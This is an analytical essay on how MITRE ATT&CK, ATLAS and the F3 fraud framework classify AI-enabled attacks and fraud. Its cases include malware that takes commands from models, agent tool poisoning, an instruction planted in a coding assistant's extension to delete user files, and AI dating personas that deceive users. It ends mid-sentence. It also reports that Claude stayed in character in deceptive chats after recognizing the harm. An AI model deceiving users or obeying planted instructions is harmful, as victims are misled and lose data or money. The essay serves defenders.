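Claude helped write GTG-5004's ransomware, but had no role once a criminal was using it. Every instruction was in the file, so an analyst could map the program like any other. In July 2025, Ukraine's national computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported malware that instead contacted a language model from the victim's computer and ran whatever commands the model sent back.

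So the file that an analyst would map was missing part of the malware's behavior. The same month, Microsoft found SesameOp, malware that also contacted an AI company's servers, but for a much more ordinary reason.

### LAMEHUG

CERT-UA found the malware, LAMEHUG, in phishing emails sent to Ukrainian officials from a compromised official account, with an archive disguised as a ministry document. Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that CERT-UA linked the activity with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) attributes it to APT28 without that caveat. Google calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL and says this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in live operations.

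LAMEHUG contained two plain-English requests for commands. The first was for commands to save details of the computer and its network to a text file. The second was for commands to copy the user's documents into the same folder as that file. LAMEHUG sent these requests to an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, hosted on the AI platform Hugging Face. The malware ran the replies without checking them and sent the results to the attackers' server.

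The program could do little without access to the model. In an analysis reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the security company Cato estimates that APT28 used about 270 Hugging Face access tokens. Google thinks the tokens were probably stolen. Having so many would have helped the attackers keep going if Hugging Face cancelled some.

The LAMEHUG requests that Google published contain no information about the victim's machine, and the results go to the attackers, not back to the model. The model might word its commands differently each time, but it could not react to what they found. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* describes LAMEHUG as adapting its behavior to evade detection, but these requests give it little ability to do so. Gianpaolo Russo, an engineer at MITRE, called the operation "fairly primitive" in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*. He said that people had scripted all the control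 and that the model handled only low-level work. His team had already built a nearly identical prototype in its lab.

### Changing commands, mostly fixed IDs

MITRE added LAMEHUG to ATT&CK in April 2026 as software S9035. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026) lists 25 techniques and sub-techniques. Nine fall under Discovery, such as listing running programs or network settings.

Most of these IDs would stay the same if the model changed its commands. Windows has several ways to list running programs, for example, and all of them count as Process Discovery (T1057). Only the procedure, here the exact command, would differ. Two analysts who open the same file of ordinary malware can find the same command, but with LAMEHUG they may see different ones.

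A few of the IDs depend on the model's choices. MITRE lists Windows Management Instrumentation (T1047), a built-in system for managing Windows computers. If the model had used PowerShell for the same job, the ID would have been T1059.001. MITRE also lists finding out who is logged in (T1033), which the request published by Google does not specifically ask for. Another run of the same file could therefore add or remove an ID or two, about as much variation as having a different analyst assign the IDs. The variation may be smaller, because a narrow request for standard Windows commands will often get much the same answer.

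The query to the model was harder to classify. MITRE listed it under Web Service: Bidirectional Communication (T1102.002), which covers malware that exchanges commands and results with its operators through a legitimate online service. The malware did receive commands through such a service, but the model wrote them instead of the attacker, and the stolen files were sent through a different channel. MITRE explains this in the free text, but a reader who saw only the ID would infer that a person had written the commands. Generate Content (T1683) didn't fit either, because MITRE's definition, as reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, excludes malicious code and scripts. MITRE added more AI-enabled techniques in version 20, six months after it wrote this entry.

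One row looks wrong for a reason unrelated to AI. MITRE lists Archive via Utility (T1560.001), which covers compressing or encrypting stolen data, but the text beside it describes an ordinary file copy.

ATT&CK is more useful for detection. Russo pointed out that a scan of the LAMEHUG file would find no malicious payload, because the model supplied the commands later. But those commands still had to run on the victim's computer. Splunk's *Analytics Story* recommends looking for chains of familiar Windows utilities and for bulk copying into the folder that LAMEHUG used. A rule based on behavior can work even when the exact command changes. Defenders can also check whether a program that contacts Hugging Face has any reason to do so.

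### SesameOp

Microsoft's incident responders discovered SesameOp while investigating an intrusion in which attackers had kept access for months. SecurityWeek's *SesameOp Malware Abuses OpenAI API* describes a complex network of web shells and compromised Visual Studio programming tools that loaded malicious code.

The attackers behind SesameOp left encrypted commands for the malware in the Assistants API, an OpenAI interface for building AI assistants. The malware collected and ran the commands, then left encrypted results there for the attackers. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), it also deleted the messages it had used. Microsoft (2025) describes the interface as a "storage or relay mechanism". This arrangement did not require a language model, and a shared online document could have served the same purpose.

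T1102.002 therefore fits SesameOp better than it fits LAMEHUG. ATT&CK also covers the rest of the SesameOp intrusion, including the web shells (T1505.003), the loading of malicious code through the altered utilities (T1574.014) and the encryption of the traffic (T1573), leaving no obvious gap. But if T1102.002 were used for both, their contact with an AI service would have the same ID, even though a model wrote the commands only in LAMEHUG.

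MITRE recorded SesameOp in ATLAS as case study AML.CS0042. The study has a single step, AI Service API (AML.T0096), which covers commands hidden in the normal traffic of an AI service. The summary mentions the web shells and altered utilities, but neither is listed as a step, so the steps leave out most of the intrusion. MITRE also names OpenAI's interface as the target, although the attackers were spying on the organization whose network they had entered.

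It is debatable whether hiding commands in AI traffic needs its own technique. Under MITRE's rules for ATT&CK, a new entry should call for different detection or prevention, and SesameOp looks much like other malware that hides in web services. The case is stronger for AI Service Web Interface (AML.T0114), which MITRE added to ATLAS in June 2026. The malware opens a public AI assistant in a browser and asks it to fetch a page the attacker controls. If the assistant works without a login, the AI company has no account or access key to cancel, so defenders have to look for automated browsing instead.

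### Newer malware in Google's reports

Google has described several other programs that query a language model while running. The status listed below for each program was current when Google reported it, and I chose the technique that most closely matches what the model does.

| Malware | What the model does | Status | Closest ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's own code | Experimental | Polymorphic Code (T1027.014) |
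| PROMPTLOCK | Writes scripts that search, steal and encrypt files | Proof of concept | Data Encrypted for Impact (T1486), for the encryption |
| QUIETVAULT | Searches the victim's computer for passwords and keys | Used in operations | Credentials In Files (T1552.001) |
| HONESTCUE | Writes code that downloads and runs more malware | Not linked to a campaign | Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105) |
| PROMPTSPY | Reads a phone's screen layout and chooses where to tap | Not found on Google Play | Input Injection (T1516), in the part for phones |

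Some of these programs were far from usable. One version of PROMPTFLUX prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's entire code every hour, but Google judged that it could not yet compromise a device, and its author had disabled its self-update function. HONESTCUE appeared in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026), and Google suspects that one person or a small group was testing it, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*.

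PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor, gives the model much more to decide than LAMEHUG does. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, reports that the malware sends Gemini a goal and a description of the buttons and text on the screen. Gemini replies with an action, such as a tap or swipe, and its position, and the malware performs it. In the first known use, the goal was to pin the malicious app in the phone's list of recent apps so that it would keep running. Menus differ between phones, so a fixed list of taps would fail on many of them. Because a separate part of the program supplies the goal, Google believes the developers intended the malware for other tasks too.

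LAMEHUG's model received no information about the victim's computer, while PROMPTSPY's model selects an action based on what is on the screen. ATT&CK's Input Injection technique covers malware that imitates a user's taps, whether a fixed script, a remote operator or a model selects them. The technique's ID would help a defender recognize the behavior but would not show that a model selected the taps.

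Other malware involves AI only before the attack. Google found that CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which suspected Russian attackers used against Ukrainian organizations, contained model-written filler code meant to make them look harmless. LONGSTREAM's filler includes 32 checks of whether the computer is on daylight saving time. Neither program needs to contact a model for the disguise to work. Attackers can also have an AI rebuild their malware on their own machines, so a victim may face changing code without any AI traffic to detect.

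### What ATLAS covers

MITRE started ATLAS in 2020 for attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) say in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that traditional security models remain essential but miss some ways of attacking AI. For example, an attacker might poison the data a model learns from, or hide instructions in a document that an AI assistant will read.

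ATLAS has tactics, techniques and sub-techniques like ATT&CK's, with IDs that begin with AML. It also has ways to reduce each risk and case studies of particular attacks. The July 2026 data contains 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK:

- Reconnaissance, Resource Development and Initial Access
- Execution, Persistence and Privilege Escalation
- Defense Evasion, Credential Access and Discovery
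- Lateral Movement, Collection and Command and Control
- Exfiltration and Impact

Many of these tactics have narrower definitions in ATLAS. For example, Initial Access means getting into an AI system, and Defense Evasion means avoiding security software that uses AI.

The other two tactics are specific to ATLAS. AI Model Access covers reaching a model, whether by sending it questions over the internet or by learning how it works inside. AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack on a model, for instance by training a similar model to practice on.

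ATLAS had no tactic for lateral movement until late October 2025. MITRE counted 15 tactics in version 5.0.0 that month, and the 2026 data dates the sixteenth, Lateral Movement (AML.TA0015), to October 27. It covers movement through an AI environment, for example towards the systems where a company stores its models. An attacker might also take over an AI agent because it has more permissions than an ordinary employee. GTG-1002's use of stolen SSH keys to move through an ordinary network still falls under ATT&CK.

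MITRE's own use of the new tactic is looser. In its eight-step ATLAS study of LAMEHUG (AML.CS0044), MITRE lists the phishing email under Lateral Movement. The attackers did send the email from one government account to other officials, but no AI environment was involved. MITRE also lists the model's generation of commands, Generate Malicious Commands (AML.T0102), under AI Attack Staging, although the attackers were using the model, not attacking it.

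In the ATLAS study of LAMEHUG, AML.T0102 records that a model generated the commands, and each step links to the next. ATT&CK's technique IDs for LAMEHUG show neither the model's role nor the order of the steps. But ATT&CK lists nine Discovery techniques for the malware, while the ATLAS study has no Discovery steps. An analyst would need both entries to see how the attack unfolded and what to look for on a Windows computer, though neither shows how long the steps took.

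### From attacks on models to attacks on agents

Version 5.0.0 of ATLAS had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE and its partners added or updated more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies in a phase of work that ended in April 2026. They also moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

Many of the additions concern AI agents. The October 2025 release included techniques for stealing passwords from an agent's settings and for sending data out through its tools. In January 2026, MITRE added a technique for using a victim's agent as a command channel (AML.T0108). In March it added one for poisoning an agent's tools (AML.T0110), which it divided into three sub-techniques in July. In MITRE's example, a poisoned email tool sends a message as requested but secretly copies it to the attacker.

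These tools can be MCP servers, like those GTG-1002 built for its own agent. But an attacker who poisons a tool wants to control someone else's agent.

In February 2026, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) investigated threats to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous supervision. The center mapped these threats to ATLAS to find the techniques that attackers depend on most, since blocking those could stop several kinds of attack. One ATLAS case study covers OpenClaw under an earlier name, ClawdBot. A researcher found hundreds of the agent's control panels exposed on the internet, some with passwords and access keys in plain text.

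### How strong the evidence is

Unlike ATT&CK, ATLAS includes many methods that only researchers have used, so MITRE grades each technique by maturity:

- Feasible means that it has worked in research.
- Demonstrated means that researchers or professional testers have made it work against a realistic AI system.
- Realized means that attackers have used it in a real incident.

The grades matter because many of the case studies are tests. Of the 14 studies numbered AML.CS0034 to AML.CS0047, nine are exercises by researchers and five are incidents. Two of the incidents are LAMEHUG and SesameOp, in which the attackers used AI services without attacking them. The third is a prototype called Skynet, which contained text meant to trick AI-based malware scanners, but the text failed against the models that researchers tried. The fourth is a failed attempt to turn Amazon's coding assistant against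 its users, and the fifth is a deepfake tool sold for defeating identity checks.

A grade of Realized does not always mean the technique worked. In the Amazon case, someone slipped instructions into an official extension for programmers, telling an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running, and the ATLAS summary repeats this. But according to the last step of the case study, the agent deleted the files and cloud resources. MITRE grades both techniques involved, Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103) and Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101), as Realized. A company that uses the grades to decide what to fix first should therefore also read the case studies.

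### AI as target, tool or infrastructure

AI can be the target of an attack, a tool that does some of the attacker's work, or infrastructure that carries the attacker's messages.

| Role of AI | Example | ATT&CK | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A poisoned tool makes a company's agent leak data | Covers the ordinary steps around the attack | Main catalogue |
| Tool | LAMEHUG gets its commands from a model | Main catalogue | Some entries, such as AML.T0102 and AML.T0103 |
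| Infrastructure | SesameOp exchanges messages through OpenAI's interface | Web Service (T1102) | AI Service API (AML.T0096) and AI Service Web Interface (AML.T0114) |

So ATLAS no longer covers only attacks on AI, although most of its tactic definitions are still written for them. This explains some of the odd choices in the LAMEHUG and SesameOp studies, where MITRE had techniques for what the AI did but had to fit them into a catalogue designed mainly for cases where an AI system is the victim.

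Some attacks involve AI in more than one role. QUIETVAULT uses AI tools that the victim has already installed, so part of the victim's system becomes the attackers' tool. GTG-1002 first deceived Claude and then used it as a tool. Google also describes a criminal group, TeamPCP, that compromised AI software to get into wider networks. An analyst might start mapping such an attack in ATLAS and finish in ATT&CK.

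Deploy AI Agent comes closer to recording autonomy than any technique in MITRE's entry for GTG-1002. Under MITRE's definition, an agent may decide for itself how to reach the attacker's goals, which leaves the attacker with less control. But the technique covers agents that attackers launch inside the victim's environment, and GTG-1002 ran Claude from its own framework, so it would not clearly apply. Where the technique does apply, its ID records that an agent was present but not how much the agent decided.

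MITRE's D3FEND catalogue connects attack techniques to defenses through the files, processes and network traffic they affect. Its page for the ATLAS technique *Generate Malicious Commands* (AML.T0102) lists none of these yet, so the ATLAS entry is still of little help to defenders. Someone trying to catch LAMEHUG would do better to start with ATT&CK's familiar Windows techniques.

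## Fraud with AI-made identities and conversations

The malware in Google's reports had to run on a victim's computer or phone, where it left traces that an analyst could map. Fraud may leave no such traces, because people who believe a false story will hire the fraudster or send the money themselves. Language models can write these stories and sustain them over thousands of messages, and other models can generate a face or a voice.

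ATT&CK has few entries for North Korean workers who get remote jobs under false names, or for dating apps full of AI personas. It is much better at describing a faked video meeting that cost an engineering company about $25 million.

### North Korean workers in remote jobs

North Korea places IT workers in foreign companies under false identities and uses their pay to fund its weapons programs. Sophos' *NICKEL TAPESTRY* lists nine other names for the scheme or the people behind it. The FBI estimates that the scheme earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to Anthropic, which described the workers' use of Claude in its August 2025 report.

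The workers had Claude invent career histories, tailor applications and prepare interview answers. They also used it during coding tests. Once hired, they relied on it for their code and for messages to colleagues. Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* describes how the workers rent accounts, use identity brokers, and have helpers look after the computers that employers send out.

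| Step | Claude's part | Closest ATT&CK entry |
|---|---|---|
| Look for suitable remote jobs | Analyzed demand for programming skills | Gather Victim Org Information (T1591), loosely |
| Create a false applicant | Wrote the career history and portfolio | Establish Accounts (T1585) and Generate Content (T1683) |
| Pass the interview | Prepared answers and helped with coding tests | Social Engineering (T1684), partly |
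| Receive a company computer and login | None reported | Valid Accounts (T1078), partly |
| Do the job | Wrote code and messages | None |
| Collect the salary | None reported | Financial Theft (T1657), doubtful |
| Pass the earnings on to North Korea | None reported | None |

The entries fit worst in the middle of the scheme, where the workers used Claude most. Anthropic found that about 80 percent of their activity was consistent with holding a job. Building the visible parts of websites made up 61 percent of the total, and interview preparation made up 10 percent.

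A worker who only does the job has no reason to act differently on the employer's network from an honest colleague. ATT&CK's Valid Accounts technique is meant for attackers who abuse someone's login, but here the employer issued the login to the person using it. It is also hard to call the salary stolen, since the employer got the work it paid for. The harm lies in the false identity and the breach of sanctions, and neither is an action on a computer system. If the worker starts copying source code, ATT&CK has many entries that describe it. Sophos says investigators have seen such workers steal intellectual property.

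MITRE's *Social Engineering: Impersonation* (2026) shows how much it matters whether the attacker poses as the recruiter or the applicant. Several of its examples involve North Korean groups and fake job interviews, and in all of them the North Koreans pose as recruiters. They want the applicant to open a malicious file, so the scheme ends with an infected computer. None of the page's examples involves a fake applicant.

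Anthropic says these workers appear unable to write code or communicate professionally without Claude, which it infers from what they asked. Its reconstructed examples include questions about how to use Outlook and what an emoticon means, which are good evidence of weak English and little office experience. The evidence that they can't program is weaker, because skilled programmers also give Claude routine work.

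If Anthropic is right, North Korea no longer needs to train each worker for years at an elite university, and one person can probably hold several jobs at once. Anthropic gives no count of workers or jobs from before and after the workers started using AI, so growth in either is a prediction. Employers can't identify these workers by looking for AI use, since honest employees use the same tools.

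### A dating network with 4,700 AI personas

In April 2026, a Chinese app studio was running more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In one two-week period, Anthropic found over 4,700 AI personas on them, which talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time. Writing that many by hand would have taken around 350 people, each typing a message every minute for eight hours a day.

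The apps, which targeted users in the United States, showed about three AI personas for every real person. The real people were gig workers who handled what Claude couldn't, such as live video calls and following users on social media. When they messaged users, a smaller model from another company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one.

Users bought coins to keep matching and chatting. The studio instructed Claude to move each conversation through a fixed series of stages, never admit that it was automated, and deflect requests for photos or calls. Other parts of the system generated fake likes and profile visits, and tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot.

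| Step | Who or what did it | Closest ATT&CK entry |
|---|---|---|
| Build the apps | The studio, using Claude | Develop Capabilities (T1587), loosely |
| Hide features from app-store reviewers | The apps' code | Execution Guardrails (T1627), in the part for phones |
| Make pictures for the personas | An image model | Generate Content (T1683) |
| Match users with personas | The apps | None |
| Build trust through conversation | Claude | Social Engineering (T1684), partly |
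| Show a real face on a video call | Gig workers | None |
| Sell coins | The apps | Financial Theft (T1657), arguably |
| Send payments to outside processors | The apps | None |

Trust-building is hard to record as a single technique. Claude sent an average of up to 94 messages to each user, and any one of them could have come from an honest match. The deception lies in the whole conversation and in the business behind it. A romance scam that lasts for months would pose the same problem on a larger scale.

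Claude could see almost as little of the scheme, because the studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app and the payments did not appear in the conversations. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, including when users disclosed serious illness or distress.

Anthropic had described a smaller, similar operation in August 2025. A bot on the messaging app Telegram, with more than 10,000 monthly users, wrote messages for romance scammers and advertised Claude as its "high EQ" (emotional intelligence) model. Scammers requested messages from the bot and sent them themselves, whereas in the dating apps Claude conducted the conversations. Both cases would map to Generate Content and Social Engineering, so the IDs would not show this main difference between them.

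Anthropic doesn't say how much money users lost. They probably spent much less on coins than victims lose in a typical investment scam, and some may have enjoyed the conversations without ever learning of the deception. The case is much better evidence of how many people an attacker can deceive at once with AI than of how much money each victim can lose.

### The $25 million video meeting

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message asking for a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video meeting with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues, all of them fake. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five bank accounts.

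Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had downloaded videos of the real people in advance and used AI to add voices. If so, the fakes didn't need to hold much of a conversation. By 2021, criminals had already used synthetic media to get victims to transfer money, according to *Deepfake Social Engineering*, a paper from that year that proposes a framework for such attacks.

This fraud is much easier to map than the other two. Collecting the videos falls under Search Open Websites/Domains (T1593), and making the fakes falls under Generate Content, which has a sub-technique for audio-visual material. The message and the meeting are Impersonation (T1684.001), and the transfers are Financial Theft. Only the movement of the money after it reached the five accounts has no entry.

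Arup said that none of its internal systems were compromised, yet ATT&CK fits this fraud well. If Arup is right, ATT&CK's gaps in fraud can't be due only to its focus on compromised systems, which is the usual explanation. Who the victim is also matters. Arup's employee was at work and used the company's payment process, so the company had records in which it could have noticed something unusual. A person who buys coins on a private phone has no security team, and the employer of a North Korean programmer sees what looks like a normal hire.

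### Where MITRE drew the line

In October 2025, MITRE asked how much of social engineering ATT&CK should cover. ATT&CK already included phishing because it often leads directly to a break-in, but phone calls to a help desk, fake colleagues and fraudulent payment requests were harder to place.

In April 2026, version 19 of MITRE ATT&CK added a technique that covers this kind of fraud, T1684. MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026) defines it by what the victim does, which may be granting access, approving a change, disclosing sensitive information or following the attacker's instructions. Its examples include password resets and financial approvals, and the possible means include recruiting processes and "AI-enabled voice interactions". Impersonation and Email Spoofing became sub-techniques of T1684. According to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update*,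 the technique applies to any channel of communication.

ATT&CK now covers the deception of an employee even if the attacker never touches a computer in the company, but the victim's action still has to be one that a defender could see. MITRE advises defenders to look for a suspicious message followed by a sensitive action, such as a payment approval that departs from the normal pattern. This advice might have helped Arup, but it would be little use against a fake applicant who goes through the normal hiring process. The platforms listed for T1684 are office software, online services and desktop operating systems, not phones.

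MITRE placed T1684 under Stealth, the tactic for avoiding detection. That placement makes sense for an intruder who calls a help desk because malware would set off an alarm. It is odd for the Arup meeting, where the criminals used the deception to get the money. Someone who reads only the tactics would see the central step of that fraud listed as a way to avoid detection.

T1684 doesn't distinguish AI deception from human deception. A cloned voice would get the same ID as a good human mimic, and an AI that phones a thousand companies would get the same ID as a person who phones one. MITRE notes that impersonation can involve multiple victims, but its example is an attacker who takes over an account at one organization and uses it to deceive others. T1684 doesn't record how many people an attacker deceives at once.

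### Catalogues made for fraud

Sundar (May 2025) wrote in *Fight Fraud with Threat-Informed Defense* that nobody had produced a detailed catalogue of financial fraud comparable to ATT&CK. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense published one, the Fight Fraud Framework (F3), in April 2026. Banks often have separate teams for cyberattacks and fraud, and F3 is meant to let both teams describe the same incident in the same terms.

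F3 has seven tactics. Five have familiar names from ATT&CK, such as Reconnaissance and Initial Access, and two are new:

- Positioning covers preparation after the criminal has gained access. Blaze Information Security's *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework* gives the example of someone who takes over a bank account, links another account to it and applies for a loan.
- Monetization covers turning stolen assets into money the criminal can use, including steps that make the money hard to trace.

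Monetization fills one of the clearest gaps in describing the three cases. An analyst could use it to label the movement of Arup's money out of the five accounts, and perhaps the transfer of North Korean workers' pay. F3 also has a technique called Create Fake Materials, with a sub-technique for fake documents, which fits an invented job applicant better than ATT&CK's general entry for content.

F3 can also describe frauds against private individuals. In *Banks Unite to Fight Financial Fraud with a Common Language*, Trifiletti applies F3 to a scam in which criminals made their calls appear to come from Chase Bank, convinced people that their accounts were in danger and got them to send money through the payment service Zelle. The bank could see the payments even though the victims were at home.

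That last condition is a design rule in *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework™ (MITRE F3™)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which requires that the institution be able to see a technique's effects during the fraud. The first version takes the perspective of banks, and a bank would see very little of the dating network. It might notice card payments to an app, but not the conversations that led to them. A second rule requires at least one cyber-based technique in each incident, so F3 excludes frauds that are purely social or paper-based.

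A third rule in F3 is that a technique describes what a criminal does, not the tool used. As in ATT&CK, a fake document therefore gets the same entry whether a model or a forger made it. F3's structure doesn't require a record of AI use. Each technique has an ID, a name and a description, but no separate field for automation or the number of victims.

In *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3*, Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron (2026) say they will add data sources and recommended defenses to F3. F3 doesn't detect fraud itself. The MITRE team told Help Net Security, in *MITRE releases a shared fraud-cyber framework built from real attack data*, that banks still need rules or models to decide which payments to block.

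MITRE built F3 partly from existing industry catalogues. One is *Leveling Up* (2025) by FS-ISAC, an organization through which financial companies share information about threats. The catalogue divides fraud into phases, including one called Positioning. The security company Group-IB, which has its own Fraud Matrix, contributed data. *FIST* (2025), an academic proposal, starts from the observation that fraud depends more on social engineering than traditional cyberattacks do. It mentions deepfakes as part of the problem.

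F-Secure's *Scam Kill Chain*, which covers scams against consumers, fits the dating network better. It begins with how scammers find people, for example by their interests or online accounts. The invented likes would fit a later entry on making the bait more credible, and the features that the apps hid from store reviewers would fit another on avoiding detection by platforms. The *Scam Kill Chain* can include such steps because it isn't limited to what a bank can see.

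### Warning signs for deepfakes

Financial regulators describe this fraud by the signs a bank might notice. In November 2024, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) published an alert with warning signs for deepfakes. These include an identity photo that looks altered or doesn't match the customer's other details, a customer who uses a webcam plug-in during a live identity check, and a photo that also appears in an online gallery of AI-made faces. A Federal Reserve guide describes methods that customers might encounter, such as a cloned voice that imitates a relative or an executive in an invented emergency.

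FinCEN's signs are most useful when someone opens an account. They could expose a criminal who uses a fake identity to open an account for receiving stolen money. They would have been less help to Arup's bank, which dealt with a real employee of its customer. They would be almost useless for the dating apps, because users paid from their own accounts and no bank saw the fake faces.

Unlike ATT&CK and F3, the alert gives banks a fixed search term to include in their reports of suspicious activity if they suspect a deepfake. Investigators can then find all of these reports, whatever type of fraud they describe.

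| | AI use | Automation | Victims handled at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | In some definitions and free text | No standard field | No standard field |
| F3 | Not part of what defines a technique | Mentions bots that submit transfers, but has no field | No field |
| FinCEN's deepfake alert | Search term for suspected deepfakes | Not recorded | Not recorded |

The search term is a crude measure. A bank will use it only if someone notices the fake, so it will miss the most convincing fakes. It also doesn't cover scams that AI conducts entirely in text, or show whether a person was controlling the deepfake. Still, adding it takes a bank almost no effort, and ATT&CK or F3 could use a similar label without creating new techniques.

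The number of victims is harder to record because few organizations can see it. One user's bank would see a few purchases of coins, whether the app had ten users or 25,000. Anthropic could count the personas because they all ran on Claude. Apple and Google could in principle have linked the apps, but the studio gave parts of the code different names in each of the 20 or so apps to keep the stores' automatic checks from detecting the similarity.

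## Agentic attack frameworks and the official warnings

In the second half of 2026, the lack of a victim count began to matter for network intrusions as well as fraud. Attackers began using free software that can direct AI agents against many organizations at once, and government agencies in several countries issued warnings about it. Most of the agencies say that the methods are old but their speed and reach are new. If they are right, ATT&CK should have an entry for nearly everything these attackers do, but no standard place to record the speed and reach.

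### ARTEX

ARTEX is a program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. According to the FBI's November 13 alert, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the user states a goal in ordinary language and ARTEX turns it into commands for a set of specialized agents, leaving the user little to do.

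ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the user connects it to one, such as Claude or GPT. In the attackers' copies that researchers analyzed, cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were the most common. These models showed no safeguards when the attacker presented the work as a penetration test. A year earlier, GTG-1002 had to build its own framework. Anthropic says that anyone can now download much of the same scaffolding in public frameworks.

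The FBI says criminals and state actors were using ARTEX by August 2026, a month after its release. The developer, who said the tool was for authorized testing, withdrew it on October 8. By then other people had copied and modified it, and a commercial edition existed. In early November researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Some probably belong to honest testers, so the total doesn't measure the number of attackers.

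Three very different sets of attackers show how widely the tool spread:

- **Attackers in South Korea.** Seven financial institutions disclosed breaches in late September and early October, as Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, recounts. The attackers found web services that returned sensitive data, swapped one record number for another, and repeated the query in bulk. The FBI puts the number of people affected at about 67,000.
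- **A Chinese state-aligned group.** Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how Storm-0940 got at customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' IT.
- **Criminals after money.** A group called Storm-3358 began using ARTEX against the financial sector in October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026).

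On October 30, Google's threat analysts and its incident-response business, Mandiant, published advice on repairing the damage. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) calls these attacks "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions". But attackers could work this way without ARTEX. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes an earlier case in which someone built a framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written playbooks. The framework compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and handled technical problems without an operator.

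### Three hours and 2,250 tenants

The best public timings come from Storm-0940. In several cases, the group went from first targeting an organization to holding privileged access (an administrator's powers) in less than three hours. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, also quotes Microsoft's statement that most of the group's targeting failed, so the three-hour figure describes some of the successes rather than a typical attempt. Skilled people can sometimes move that fast too, but a small team would find it hard to do so at many organizations in the same few weeks.

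Microsoft said ARTEX let the group "reach more than 2,250 tenants at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute" (quoted in Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*). A tenant is one customer's separate area in a shared cloud service. The three-hour figure is better evidence of what the agents added than this rate is. Ordinary scripts have long been able to send sign-in attempts in bulk, but getting from a first foothold to an administrator's account usually involves a series of choices.

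It is also unclear how many of the 2,250 tenants the attackers entered. The FBI's alert says that the compromise "enabled access to" them, while the version reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) says that it "resulted in attempted sign-ins". The second wording better fits Microsoft's remark that most of the targeting failed. The difference matters a great deal to the organizations, but an analyst could give both versions the same ID, Trusted Relationship (T1199), which covers reaching a victim through a supplier.

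### The FBI's mapping

The November alert includes a table that matches ARTEX activity to ATT&CK. For each phase of an attack, it describes what the attackers did and lists the technique IDs. For the six phases from initial reconnaissance to lateral movement, it lists 33 different IDs. None of them refers to AI, and a team of people could use all 33 techniques without it.

One ID has an extra digit, and the FBI describes a way of copying passwords from the server that manages a network's accounts but leaves out the technique's ID (T1003.006). Neither mistake has anything to do with AI.

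Speed and volume appear only in the descriptions, not in the technique IDs. The agents took less than a second per check to test what stolen cloud credentials could do, sent more than 500 requests in search of hidden web directories, and listed over 110,000 objects in a victim's Active Directory. The Active Directory listing is Account Discovery: Domain Account (T1087.002), the same ID an intruder would get for looking up the members of one department.

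A list of technique IDs doesn't show how many times an agent repeated a technique, but it grows when the agent fails and tries a different one. The FBI lists four IDs under lateral movement, and notes that security software on the victim's machines blocked the attempts. A human expert who moved through the network on the first try would have only one ID, so the less dangerous attacker would have the longer list.

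Classifying attacks by technique can also hide their variety. The FBI describes 15 kinds of entry, from weak administrator passwords to SQL injection. Around ten are flaws in web applications, and nearly all of those fall under Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190). MITRE's curators had good reasons for making the technique so broad, but it hides the persistence of an agent that tries ten kinds of flaw until one works. The table also combines several campaigns, so a reader can't distinguish one attacker trying 15 ways into a single company from 15 attackers trying one each.

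### GTG-20006 and the malware that agents rebuilt

ARTEX attacks are fast and noisy. A Russian espionage group described in Anthropic's September 2026 report used agents for the slower task of keeping its malware working after defenders had learned to recognize it.

Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and considers its activity consistent with Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and companies that make drones or drone parts. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority. It also compromised at least three companies that run guest WiFi for hotels, so it could send malware to guests' phones and computers.

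The operators used AI at every stage. Agents registered web addresses for phishing, set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. They also ran commands on victims' systems and moved through networks, under the operators' direction. The operators stepped in mainly to edit the instruction files for these workflows.

The group's own malware went through a loop:

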